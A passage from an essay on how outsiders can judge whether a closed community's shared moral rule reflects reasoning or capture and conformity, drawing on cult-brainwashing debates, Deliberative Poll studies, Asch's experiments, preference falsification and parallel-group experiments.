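These are real tests, though some would be hard to carry out. If Zablocki is right, a thoroughly captured group might have no guards or informers, because it wouldn't need them. A visitor who saw settlers coming and going freely might conclude that they were free to disagree, when the family could rely on them to obey.

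Exit costs can be a mark of capture, but they can also rise for other reasons. If half of a commune's 100 members would leave for $1,000 and the other half only for $100,000, the average exit cost is $50,500. If the first half leave, the average rises to $100,000, although nobody's own exit cost has changed. Zablocki avoids this error by comparing each person's exit costs before and after. But exit costs also rise for anyone who makes friends, marries or learns a trade in a place. Robbins asks whether someone who loves their spouse is a prisoner of the marriage. To show that the group's methods caused the rise, a researcher would need to compare its members with people who had spent as long in a similar group that didn't use those methods.

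### The dispute over brainwashing

Zablocki's fiercest critic is the psychologist Dick Anthony, who wrote a 103-page reply in the same 2001 book as the theory. Anthony argues that theories of brainwashing rest on an unstated assumption that victims lose their free will, which no observation could confirm. Zablocki denies assuming this and says only that groups can make some choices harder, as every society does. He also divided Anthony's reply into 98 statements and, as the only rater, found none that disputed the theory, was relevant to it and was correct.

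Richardson's main evidence against brainwashing theories is that so many people leave. The Family, formerly the Children of God, had recruited more than 57,000 people over 25 years but had only about 3,000 adult members when he wrote. The Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members. These numbers refute the popular idea that cults can keep anyone they recruit. They are weaker evidence against Zablocki, who replies that a group can lose most of its recruits and still have a stable core of people who find it very hard to leave. Anthony proposed a fairer test of whether totalist groups lose fewer members than other groups and whether members who want to leave have great difficulty doing so. Zablocki doesn't accept high or low turnover as a measure of how hard it is to leave, so he needs to measure that difficulty in individual members, as his theory requires.

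Robbins raises a different objection to the word "brainwashing", quoting the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's remark that people use it only for influence they disapprove of. When cult members shower a newcomer with affection, critics call it "love bombing", but people who have been talked out of a cult praise the warm, family atmosphere of the centres where they recover. Robbins adds that defenders of cults have the opposite bias, describing life inside the group sympathetically and treating efforts to get members out as coercion.

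Zablocki answers that his definition is morally neutral, and that the same steps could lead to what others would call a religious conversion. This seems fair, but it means that an outsider could confirm every prediction in the table and still not know whether the group had wronged anyone. The finding would still matter for judging the settlers' letter. If members adopt whatever their leader believes, as the followers of Goldman's guru do, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the leader's word, whether the leader is good or bad.

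Most participants in this dispute are aligned with one side. Zablocki published his defence in a journal from the network that studies and warns about cults. Anthony was a devotee of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba, and Robbins was also involved in that movement. Richardson defends the freedom of minority religions and calls the brainwashing charge a "social weapon". Stephen Kent, who documents some of these loyalties with Lindquist, has himself accused Scientology of brainwashing. Both sides have supplied expert witnesses in court. Clinicians seem more comfortable with the term "brainwashing". In *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, Italian psychologists rated its suitability 4.20 out of 5.

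The sociologist Eileen Barker's 1984 study of the Unification Church found that most people who attended its workshops never joined, a standard argument against brainwashing. But Kent and Lindquist report that she later interviewed a woman who had been groomed as a suicide bomber, and that Barker concluded social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an almost irresistible degree.

### Learning that you are not fit to decide

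Metz (2025) argues in *Unlearning Agency*, a paper in the philosophy journal Ergo, that some cults do another kind of harm by reversing the education in which children normally learn that they can make decisions and answer for them. These cults teach members that they aren't qualified to decide things or solve problems for themselves, and that they shouldn't want to be separate individuals. Members can still work out how to carry out an order, but they no longer think it is their place to question it.

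Metz's main example is Heaven's Gate, an American group whose members expected to leave Earth by spaceship. Several of the men volunteered for castration and tossed a coin to decide who would go first. A psychiatrist who examined one member seeking the operation found no psychosis and judged his wish authentic and long-standing. Talking to members one at a time may therefore reveal little about capture.

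The way the group organised daily life revealed more about capture. Members had a notebook that specified how large to make pancakes and how to cut them. They took similar new names, practised speaking in the same even voice, and left the house only with a partner, who also listened to their phone calls. The night before 39 of them killed themselves, they all ordered the same restaurant meal and ate it in the same way.

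Metz locates the harm in how members acquire their beliefs, so a group could do the same damage while teaching nothing false. This makes the account suitable for an outsider who doesn't know whether the group's beliefs are true. But visible uniformity isn't enough to establish the harm, since soldiers and nuns also dress alike and follow orders. Metz replies that modern armies train soldiers to solve problems when their officers are absent and to resist illegal orders, and that a nun can take a vow of obedience while still judging her convent's plans for herself. That is plausible, but an observer can't see a nun's private judgement.

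An observer could see what people do when no rule covers a situation. For example, if a flood covers the lower field while the landowning family is away, the settlers might organise a response or wait for instructions. Even a good response would not settle whether the group is captured, because Metz notes that people can lose confidence in some areas and keep it in others, and that some members feel able to choose the means to a goal but not to question the goal. A settler might handle the flood very well and still think it wasn't her place to have an opinion about promises to the dead. The observer should also ask whether ordinary settlers have ever decided a hard case about a promise without asking the family.

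### A monastery and an abusive commune

A well-run monastery is a useful comparison because it is strict in most of the ways that alarm visitors to cults. The columns below describe general types. Some real monasteries have been abusive and would belong in the third column.

| Feature | Well-run monastery | Abusive commune | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience, shared dress, new names | Yes | Yes | No, it registers strictness |
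| Confession | Regular, and the confessor keeps it secret | Regular, and leaders use what they hear | Only the use made of it does |
| Joining | Candidates learn the rule and live by it for years before final vows | Newcomers learn the full terms after giving up jobs and savings | Yes |
| Leader's position | The written rule binds the leader, who answers to someone outside | The leader makes personal exceptions and answers to nobody | Yes |
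| Daily decisions | Fixed routine, but members deal with the unexpected | Members ask permission even for trifles | Partly |
| Outsiders | Little contact, but members trust a good doctor or an old friend | Leaders discredit all outsiders | Yes, if nothing can earn trust |
| Leaving | Painful, because members lose companions and a way of life | Leaders add threats, shunning or loss of property | The added penalties do, the pain alone does not |

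Obedience, like sincerity, doesn't help an outsider tell the two kinds of group apart if it is equally common in both. Suppose, to invent more figures, that leaders punish people for leaving in 70% of abusive communes and only 10% of monasteries. An outsider who started with a 20% suspicion of capture would raise it to 64% on finding such a penalty, or lower it to about 8% on finding that there was none.

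How people join can be especially informative, though perhaps not often. The legal scholar Richard Delgado argued that recruits to some cults learn the truth about the group only after they have lost the ability to refuse. Robbins visited several groups and thought this uncommon. Hare Krishna made new members wait six months, and at a Unification Church workshop the early exercises and long lectures made the regime fairly obvious, even though the organisers played down the link with their leader. An outsider has good reason to be suspicious of a group that hides its terms, but openness about them is weaker evidence in a group's favour, because many authoritarian groups are open too.

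A leader who knows what visitors look for can also imitate some of these marks. The landowning family could write a rule that binds its own members and invite a cousin to be the inspector. The outsider would want to know whether the family had ever lost anything because of the rule, and whether an inspector had ever found against them.

The comparison also leaves out settlers who never chose to join. Monks choose the life as adults, but most younger settlers grew up with the rule about the dead, and leaving would mean losing everyone they know. The closest equivalent to a monastery's trial period would be a year in the town, with a place kept for them at home. An outsider could ask whether any young settler has had such a year, and how the others treated those who decided not to come back.

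## Can the pattern of opinion change tell argument from conformity?

The way a group is organised can show that its members have reason to fear dissenting, but not that fear changed their minds. An outsider might hope to tell whether it did from how their opinions changed over time. Suppose the settlers had recorded every year how strongly each of them believed that promises to the dead are binding. The record might look different if they had reached the present rule by argument than if they had given in to each other.

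Political scientists have looked for such a difference in organised discussions, where they can survey people before and after. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues analysed 21 Deliberative Polls. At these events, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small moderated groups, questions experts, and fills in an anonymous questionnaire at the start and the end.

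### Three ways for a group to move

Each participant's view of a policy gets a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Luskin and colleagues then measure three changes that critics of group discussion worry about:

- *Homogenization* is a fall in the spread of views: H = standard deviation before − standard deviation after.
- *Polarization* is movement of the group's mean towards the nearer end of the scale: P = (mean after − mean before) × S, where S is 1 if the mean started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below.
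- *Domination* is movement towards the views of the group's socially advantaged members: D = (mean after − mean before) × R, where R is 1 if the advantaged members' mean started above the whole group's and −1 if it started below.

Negative values indicate the opposite changes, such as views spreading out. Luskin and colleagues count men, the better educated and people with higher incomes as advantaged. In the settlement, the landowning family would be the obvious group to count as advantaged.

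They think discussion can change views in two ways. One is *social dynamics*. People want approval and avoid disagreement, which should draw views together and push the group further in the direction it already leaned. Less advantaged members are also often less assertive or get less of a hearing, so the group should move towards the views of more advantaged members. If social dynamics drive the change, all three measures should be positive on average and in well over half the cases.

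The other is *weighing the merits*, in which people consider the arguments with an open mind. This should bring them closer to their full-consideration attitudes, the views they would hold after unlimited information and reflection. Weighing the merits has no built-in direction. Some people arrive with views that are too extreme because they mostly talk to people like themselves, and others with views that are too lukewarm because they have never paid attention. Good discussion would correct either problem. Luskin and colleagues see no strong reason to think one is much more common than the other, so they expect each measure to be positive about half the time.

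Their data cover 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, which give 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue.

| Change | Share of pairs showing it | Average size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 | 0.010 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 | 0.005 |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.000 | 0.005 |
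| Domination by people with all three advantages | 46.6% | −0.015 | 0.007 |

These changes are tiny. In a typical group of twenty, homogenization of 0.015 requires only two people to move 0.1 closer to the mean. People did change their minds, by an average of 0.20 on the scale, but not in the directions that social dynamics would predict. Better-educated participants even moved further towards the less educated (0.057) than the less educated moved towards them (0.023).

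Luskin and colleagues conclude that the participants mostly weighed the merits. That seems the best reading of the data, but it depends on their guess about the views people held before the discussion. If most groups' initial views were too lukewarm, good discussion should have polarized them, and the lack of polarization would be a bad sign. The three measures would also miss some kinds of pressure. For instance, if participants had all deferred to the experts on the panel, this might not have shown up as polarization or domination.

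### A group of four

Suppose four settlers rate how binding promises to the dead are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as binding as promises to the living). Their ratings are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 before a winter of discussion, and 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 after it.

The mean has risen from 0.65 to 0.75, and the standard deviation has fallen from about 0.11 to 0.05. H is therefore about 0.06 and P is 0.10, both far above the averages in the Deliberative Polls. D is also 0.10 if the members of the landowning family are the two settlers who started highest, but −0.10 if they are the two who started lowest.

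The doubters may have changed their minds because someone raised the case of a sailor who will never return, and they couldn't explain why a promise to him should bind if a promise to a dead man doesn't. Or they may have conformed because they noticed that some people had stopped lending them tools. All eight ratings fit both explanations equally well.

An outsider could not say which change was for the better without knowing the settlers' full-consideration attitudes, the views they would settle on after unlimited reflection. Luskin and colleagues define how *appropriate* a person's view is as 1 minus its distance from that person's full-consideration attitude. If all four settlers would settle on 0.8, the average appropriateness of their views rose from 0.85 to 0.95. If they would all settle on 0.5, it fell from 0.85 to 0.75. Nobody observes these attitudes, and Luskin and colleagues only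 assume that they exist.

These studies need many groups because any one group may homogenize or polarize however good its discussion is, and only the overall pattern is informative. Suppose groups under heavy pressure homogenize 90% of the time (an invented figure), compared with 59.5% in the Deliberative Polls. An outsider who put the chance of heavy pressure at 20% would raise it only to 27% on learning that one group's views had drawn together. With a hundred groups, the outsider could easily tell a 60% rate from a 90% rate, but there is only one settlement, and nobody can rerun its thirty years.

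The settlement also has no first questionnaire recording the settlers' earlier views, so an outsider can't calculate any of the three measures. Old letters and minutes might help a little, though the people who wrote about the rule were probably those who felt most strongly about it.

### Who changed places

Means and spreads don't show which people moved, which Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* is often more revealing. Conformity would tend to move everyone towards the group's average, leaving the most sceptical member still the most sceptical. If people reconsider, some sceptics become supporters and some supporters develop doubts.

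For example, the four settlers might have ended at 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, listed in the same order as before. H and P would be unchanged, but the two greatest doubters would now be the rule's firmest supporters. Goyal and colleagues measure such changes in order with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of people. It is 1 if all pairs keep their order and −1 if all of them reverse. In the original example, none of the six pairs reverses, although two end in a tie. In the new one, four reverse.

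Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two online Deliberative Polls that Stanford researchers ran with the technology company Meta. In each, a control group answered both questionnaires but did not take part in the event. In 2022, when people in 32 countries discussed rules for virtual worlds, the median τ was 0.248 among participants and 0.296 in the control group. In 2023, when the subject was generative AI, the figures were 0.327 and 0.385. Participants changed places more than the control group on 69 of 71 questions in the first event and 41 of 44 in the second.

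Members of the control groups also changed places a great deal, although they only answered the same questions twice, without any discussion. Their views converged too. In 2022, the spread of their answers fell on 69 of the 71 questions, while among participants it rose on 28. An outsider who sees a group's views converge and blames conformity could therefore be seeing little more than noise in people's answers.

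A change in the order of who is most convinced is probably modest evidence of argument. If the family pressured only the two tenants who doubted most, those two might become more convinced than everyone else. And an argument that all four settlers found equally convincing would leave their order unchanged.

### Why like-minded groups behave differently

An experiment in Colorado produced the distortions that were almost absent from the Deliberative Polls. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) describes how 63 citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Disagreement shrank within the groups and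 grew between the two cities.

The groups in Colorado tried to agree on a joint verdict, but members also recorded their own views anonymously before and after. Those anonymous views shifted, so members were not just pretending to agree in front of the group.

A set of American town hall meetings offers a useful contrast because these also put ordinary citizens around a table. In June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks invited nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities to discuss the federal budget deficit, and assigned them to tables at random. Some tables were mostly conservative and others mostly liberal only by chance, so researchers could attribute systematic differences between tables to the people each participant sat with.

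Participants moved towards the views of their table. But liberals at liberal tables didn't become especially liberal, nor conservatives at conservative tables especially conservative, as you would expect if like-minded company makes people extreme. People also influenced each other on particular policies in ways unrelated to left and right. Those who found the discussion informative tended to move against their own side, with liberals becoming more willing to cut programmes and conservatives more willing to tax the rich. Opinions didn't polarize at an earlier event on health care in California either.

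| | Colorado | Deliberative Polls | Town halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sat together | People from one like-minded city | A random mix | A random mix from each city |
| Task | Try to agree on a verdict | Form one's own opinion | Discuss and prioritise options |
| Information | Mostly what members brought | Balanced briefing and expert panels | Balanced reading and videos |
| Moderator | No | Yes | Yes |
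| Polarization | Clear | None on average | None found |

Luskin and colleagues single out three design features that probably matter most. If a group has to reach a consensus, its members will move closer together whether or not anyone persuades them. If members announce their conclusions early, by a show of hands for example, others may go along with them, so moderators at Deliberative Polls discourage this. And a random mix of people is likely to bring up arguments on both sides. No experiment has varied all these features one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain.

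A closed group resembles the groups in Boulder more than those in a Deliberative Poll. The settlers share a background, have to agree on a common rule, and hear few arguments from outside. An outsider should therefore expect their views to have grown more uniform and more extreme, even if nobody tried to manipulate them.

A group can polarize even if no one fears disapproval. In a mostly liberal group, most of the arguments people think of will be liberal. A member who weighs them all fairly will still become more liberal, because she never hears the rest. The settlers could likewise have followed the arguments honestly and been misled by which ones they heard. Even a perfect test for telling argument from conformity wouldn't detect this.

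### Do better arguments move people more?

If people respond to reasons, well-supported statements should move them more than bare assertions. Goyal and colleagues tested this with transcripts from *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 event at which 617 young Americans discussed electoral reform, climate policy and the economy in 116 online groups. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements on whether the speaker supported or opposed the proposal, backed up the point with examples or anecdotes, and said anything new.

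Groups moved towards the side their members spoke up for. On a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (supportive), each extra point of average support was associated with a shift of 1.60 points out of 10 in the group's opinion. When statements scored one point higher for justification, on a scale from 1 to 5, the predicted shift grew to about 2.07 points. Novelty made no detectable difference. The pattern also held for people who said nothing on the topic, so speakers persuading themselves can't fully explain it.

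This is some evidence that reasons matter, but it doesn't show that good arguments won. A statement scored well for justification if it contained an example or anecdote, and a manipulator can supply those as easily as anyone. Conformity would also lead people to move with the general mood of the room. Novelty had no effect, which counts slightly against the view that participants were learning, since people usually learn from points they haven't heard before. However, Goyal and colleagues suspect that their measure of novelty may be at fault. They also warn that the data don't establish causes. Some participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly.

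The same event suggests that speaking time can be a poor guide to influence. Men spoke for about a third longer than other participants on the first day and about 50% longer on the second. Yet groups moved towards the men's starting position on only 55% of questions, barely more than chance. A visitor who heard the landowning family do most of the talking at a meeting would still not know whether the family had influenced anyone.

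### When the right answer is known

Solomon Asch could identify conformity with confidence in his line experiment because he knew the right answers. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake, but those who heard a unanimous majority give a wrong answer repeated it about a third of the time. In interviews afterwards, some said they had begun to doubt what they saw, while others admitted they had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out.

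The finding has held up well. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 subjects, partly to find out whether Asch's result applied only to American students of his day, and found much the same rate. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, a record of attempts to repeat Asch's study, lists a second successful replication from Bosnia and Herzegovina, where subjects followed the majority in 35.4% of the critical trials. Of the personality traits Franzen and Mader measured, only openness was convincingly related to conforming, so an outsider couldn't easily predict which settlers would give in. They caution in PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023) that their subjects were students and that they offered only a small sum for correct answers.

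An outsider can't count the settlers' errors, because a promise to the dead can't be measured the way Asch's lines could. But two of Asch's variations suggest things to look for. When one confederate gave the right answer, subjects went along with the majority only about a quarter as often as before. So if someone in the settlement dissents openly and lives there in peace, the others' agreement is better evidence. Conformity also fell sharply when subjects wrote their answers privately instead of saying them aloud. A gap between what people say in public and in private is therefore a sign of pressure, and an outsider can look for it without knowing which answer is right.

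### Public agreement and private doubt

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people weigh the satisfaction of speaking their mind against the harm it will do them, which depends on how many others are already speaking out.

As a result, the amount of open dissent can be a poor guide to the amount of doubt. Suppose ten settlers privately reject the rule about the dead. The first would say so whatever happened, the second would speak if one person had, the third if two had, and so on. All ten will end up speaking. Now suppose the second settler is slightly more timid and needs to hear two people first. Only the first speaks, and the village appears united against one dissenter, even though all ten still privately reject the rule. Kuran uses this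 reasoning to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including people who had opposed it for years.

The simplest way to look for hidden doubt is a secret ballot. If all the adults raise their hands for the rule but a third of them vote against it in secret, an outsider has strong evidence of pressure. A unanimous secret ballot is harder to interpret, because people who doubt that it is secret may still hide their dissent. In a small settlement, people may recognise each other's handwriting. Even an anonymous count can be dangerous, because three votes against the rule would set everyone guessing who cast them.

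A *list experiment* offers more protection, since no one reveals an answer to the sensitive question. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I prefer barley to oats". The other sees the same four and a fifth, "A promise to a dead parent may lapse if the children are in need." Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people presumably accept the fifth.

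List experiments are imprecise. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points, so if the estimate is 30%, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 58%. The settlement has only 200 people, some of them children, so a list experiment there would detect only massive dissent. The method also fails to protect a settler who agrees with all five statements, because her answer of five reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one.

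### When the gap closes

These methods detect people who say one thing and believe another. Over time, though, people may come to believe what they were once pressed to say. Someone who has to defend a rule in public every year will look for reasons to think it right, and will usually find some. People who hide their doubts also keep their neighbours from hearing the arguments for those doubts. Kuran thinks this is how falsified preferences eventually change real ones. When nobody dares to express an opinion, few people eventually think of it, and children who never hear it have no hidden disagreement to detect.

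After that, a secret ballot will be unanimous and sincere, and the settlement will look just like one whose members reasoned their way to the rule. The results from the Colorado groups suggest that private views can start to change within a single meeting, though the members may have been responding to arguments rather than conforming.

How much an outsider can learn from a ballot therefore depends on when the pressure began. Suppose that it would reveal a gap in 80% of settlements where the pressure is five years old, but in only 20% where it is thirty years old. Suppose also that it would show one in 5% of settlements that got there by reflection, perhaps because some people are shy, and that the outsider starts with a 20% suspicion of pressure. The figures are invented, but the results show how quickly the evidence fades:

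| Age of the suspected pressure | Chance of pressure if the ballot shows a gap | Chance of pressure if it shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | 5% |
| 30 years | 50% | 17% |

The outsider could have learned a lot from an early ballot, whether or not it showed a gap. After thirty years, a ballot that shows no gap hardly changes the outsider's opinion.

An outsider who arrives late might do better to compare generations. If older settlers voted against the rule in secret and younger ones didn't, the first generation may have given in and the second grown up believing in it. Or the young may have understood something their parents were slow to accept. The outsider could ask the older settlers what they used to say about the rule and when they stopped.

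## What is learned by comparing separate groups that began alike?

An outsider who studies only one settlement can't tell which parts of its history were accidents. The founders could instead have split up on arrival into five villages in separate valleys, with families assigned by lot and no contact afterwards. Thirty years later, people in all five might believe that promises to the dead are binding, or people in only one might.

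Villages that began alike should end up with different rules if chance or the first few speakers decided the outcome, and should mostly agree if reasons did, since every village had access to the same reasons. No real settlement has four copies, though an emulated one could. But researchers have compared separate groups that began alike on smaller questions, such as which songs people like.

### Eight charts for the same songs

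Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. Some participants chose alone. The researchers split the rest at random into eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

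A song's share of the downloads differed more between these worlds than between random halves of the people who chose alone. The songs most popular with people who chose alone rarely flopped, the least popular rarely became hits, and those in between could end up almost anywhere. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. This made the counts harder to ignore, and the songs' success became more unequal and less predictable.

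Listeners in the same world therefore agreed more with each other, but the differences between worlds increased. Salganik and colleagues add that someone who saw only one world would find its hits easy to explain afterwards. A visitor to a village that unanimously supports the rule could make the same mistake, because the process that produced this agreement might have united the next valley against the rule.

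Someone who controls what people believe about each other's choices can also steer the outcome. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking and showed the false version to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A landowning family could do something similar by announcing early that nearly everyone already accepted its rule.

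### Which party favours what?

Musical taste is far from morality, but *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) covers opinions that are closer to it. The study used 20 political and cultural statements on which Democrats and Republicans had few settled views, on subjects such as robot lawyers, great books and banning cryptocurrencies. In the first experiment, 2,271 Americans answered in ten separate groups, or "worlds". Participants in eight of the worlds could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and those in the other two couldn't.

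This information more than doubled the average gap between the parties, but on 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For example, Democrats backed a statement about students' character in one world, while Republicans backed it in four others. If you picked two of the eight worlds and one statement at random, the chance that the parties had swapped sides was 49%, about the same as a coin toss.

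The first ten people to answer strongly influenced those who came later. Their party split on a statement correlated at 0.67 with the split among everyone who answered after them. The split among people who answered without seeing others' views correlated with that later split at only 0.18 (the article also gives this figure as 0.43).

A second experiment, with 2,310 people, reversed this order. Participants now chose an explanation for the parties' views, then competed for $100 by predicting which party would agree with a statement. Macy and colleagues had expected this to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it, apparently because people thought more about the statements themselves. The first ten answers now correlated with later ones at only 0.42, while the views of people who answered without seeing others' correlated with them at 0.69. The same 20 statements that gave close to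 random results when people mostly followed their party gave fairly predictable ones when people considered their content.

### Do groups correct themselves?

The sociologist van de Rijt argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that such accidents usually don't last. Say a bad song has 70% of the downloads so far. If only 60% of newcomers choose it, even with its popularity attracting some of them, its share will fall. The next newcomers will see a smaller lead, and the better song will slowly catch up. Van de Rijt reanalysed earlier experiments in which people at first saw information that heavily favoured the worse options, and found that the better ones gained ground in all of them. In a new experiment with enough participants for each trial to settle down, the better option won every time.

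Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of their participants and found no sign that the worlds were growing more alike. They think the results differed because of what people could see. A download count changes a little with each dissenter, so dissent accumulates, but their participants saw only which party was ahead, and one Democrat disagreeing with the others usually didn't change that. They accept that the worlds might have converged if the experiment had gone on indefinitely.

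The settlers probably have the less helpful kind of information. They know that "we keep faith with the dead", but not that, say, 35% of their neighbours have doubts. A village that regularly published the results of secret ballots would have a better chance of correcting an early accident. But self-correction also requires that individuals lean at least slightly towards the better answer when the majority isn't influencing them. That is plausible for songs, where "better" just means more popular with people who chose alone, but nobody knows whether it is true of promises to the dead.

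Participants in these experiments also couldn't argue with each other. Replicated citizens' juries would be a closer test for moral questions. An organiser could draw ten juries at random from one town, have the same witnesses address them all, and ask each jury whether a promise to a dead parent may lapse if the children are in need. If nine juries gave the same answer, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to whoever happened to speak first. The small groups in a Deliberative Poll already come close to this design. But they all get the same briefing, and a slanted briefing could also lead them to the same answer.

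### What five matching answers are worth

Agreement between separate groups is strong evidence of insight if the only alternative explanation is chance. Suppose five villages each pick at random from four possible rules about the dead. Each of the other four villages has a 1 in 4 chance of matching the first, so all five match with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. If villages with real insight would always agree, then agreement is 256 times as likely under insight as under chance.

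Now allow a 10% chance that the villages have a *shared bias*, an error they had in common from the start, which leads them all to the same answer. The probability that *n* villages agree without insight becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹

For five villages this is about 0.10, so the ratio falls from 256 to about 10. Adding villages shrinks only the second term, so the ratio can never exceed 10.

| Villages that all agree | Ratio if there is no shared bias | Ratio with a 10% chance of shared bias | Ratio with a 1% chance |
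|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 6.4 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 9.7 | 72 |
| 10 | 262,144 | 10 | 100 |

An outsider who was initially 20% confident that insight explained the villages' answer would become 98% confident after five villages gave the same answer, if there were no chance of a shared bias. With a 10% chance of a shared bias, the outsider would reach only 71%, and would still be at 71% after a million villages agreed. Agreement among three villages with a 1% chance of a shared bias is better evidence than agreement among any number with a 10% chance, so looking for groups with different backgrounds helps more than looking for more groups.

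The ratio is lower still if insight doesn't guarantee agreement. If five insightful villages would all agree only 60% of the time, five matching answers have a ratio of 5.8, and a split would lower the outsider's belief in insight from 20% to about 10%. A split is hard to interpret because honest villages may also disagree. Ammann doubts that each person has a single view they would reach after full consideration, and the same may be true of villages.

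For the five villages, 10% looks too low. They all inherited one funeral service, and a line in it could have misled them all. If each village also has a family that got its land through deathbed grants, that family has a reason to promote the rule, and the same kind of capture could happen five times without any contact between the families. The rule might also degenerate in the same way in each village, since people probably forget exceptions more easily than they invent new ones.

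So comparing groups that began alike can expose the effects of chance and of the people who spoke first, but not an error the groups all started with. Exposing that error requires groups that began differently. If a fishing port, a convent and a mining camp had each come to the rule about the dead without hearing of the others, their agreement would be stronger evidence for the rule than the agreement of the five villages. An outsider would learn less from disagreement between them, because it could simply reflect their different beginnings.

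### Did societies reach liberal values separately?

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, makes an argument from agreement on the largest scale, using the spread of liberal values as evidence that they are true. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence. He gives three reasons why the trend towards it doesn't look like a random walk: views on slavery, war, torture, votes for women and other issues have all moved towards this outlook; they have kept moving that way for centuries; and the change has affected nearly every society.

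Huemer compares this with science, where early societies also held many different views and later converged. Ancient Egyptians had a story in which the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, but modern Egyptian astronomers agree with Japanese ones. He also describes how people could come to accept moral truth without any one of them seeing all of it. Some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours, so they notice an error and persuade others, and the next generation starts from there. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted his position, they could more easily see that atheists deserved toleration too.

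The societies may not have been separate, which would weaken the comparison. Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that they influenced each other through example, negotiation, soft power and force. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations. The issues weren't separate either, since opponents of slavery, racism and the subordination of women borrowed each other's arguments.

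Societies also had causes in common. Many grew richer, healthier and better educated, and many lived through the same world wars. Industry and global trade gave them similar problems, which often lead to similar rules. Hopster cites Pleasants, who found that people disputed the morality of slavery well before abolitionism gained momentum, and that campaigns succeeded once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. A shared psychology may have contributed too. People generally dislike being caught in an inconsistency, so an argument for treating like cases alike can persuade people almost anywhere.

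Huemer anticipates some of this. He argues that even if industry made slavery unprofitable, it would be a great coincidence if unrelated trends had also made torture, conquest and male-only voting less attractive at the same time. This is a good reply to anyone who explains each issue separately, but not to Hopster, who offers causes that affected many issues and countries at once. Huemer charts the abolition of slavery in 49 countries, but those countries are not independent pieces of evidence, and neither are the 200 settlers.

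The coherence of liberal values is better evidence than the number of countries, but it has limits too. In the eight worlds where Macy's participants could see which party was ahead, unrelated opinions became linked. In one of these worlds, a majority of Republicans agreed with each of the statements on great books, obedience and petrol engines, while Democrats opposed all three. Knowing which opinions went together in one world barely helped predict which would go together in another. Huemer could fairly answer that liberal views share a common principle and those bundles did not. But a common principle could also spread because people like to be consistent, whether or not it is true.

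Hopster's explanation doesn't discredit liberal values either. He rejects moral truths that are independent of human minds, but learning from a terrible war or noticing an inconsistency is still a respectable way to change one's mind. His objection shows only that when societies trade, fight and negotiate with each other, their agreement can't be counted as if each had reached its view alone. If five isolated settlements converged after losing touch, they couldn't have copied each other, although their agreement could still come from something they all brought with them.

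### Testing one history for drift

Without parallel villages, an outsider can compare the settlement's history with what chance alone would have produced. Geneticists do this when they ask whether a gene became common because it was useful or by chance. Their usual model of chance, the Wright–Fisher model, also describes random copying. Suppose each speaker at a funeral copies the wording of a randomly chosen earlier speech. The share of speeches with a given wording stays the same on average, but it wanders, and eventually one wording disappears. The share wanders faster when there are fewer speeches to copy.

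The *frequency increment test* looks for a push in one direction. For each step between two dates, it compares the change in a wording's share with the amount of change expected from random copying:

Y = (new share − old share) / √(2 × old share × (1 − old share) × time between the dates)

Under drift, the values of Y should scatter around zero. A t-test shows whether their average is further from zero than the scatter would explain.

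For example, settlers might once have said at funerals that we keep faith with the dead "as if" they could hold us to it, and later that we do so "because" they can. Take 20 speeches from each of five equal periods, and two records that both begin with 20% of speakers saying "because" and end with 70%:

| Record | Share saying "because" in each period | Average Y | Probability of a result this extreme under drift |
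|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20%, 30%, 45%, 55%, 70% | 0.19 | 0.002 |
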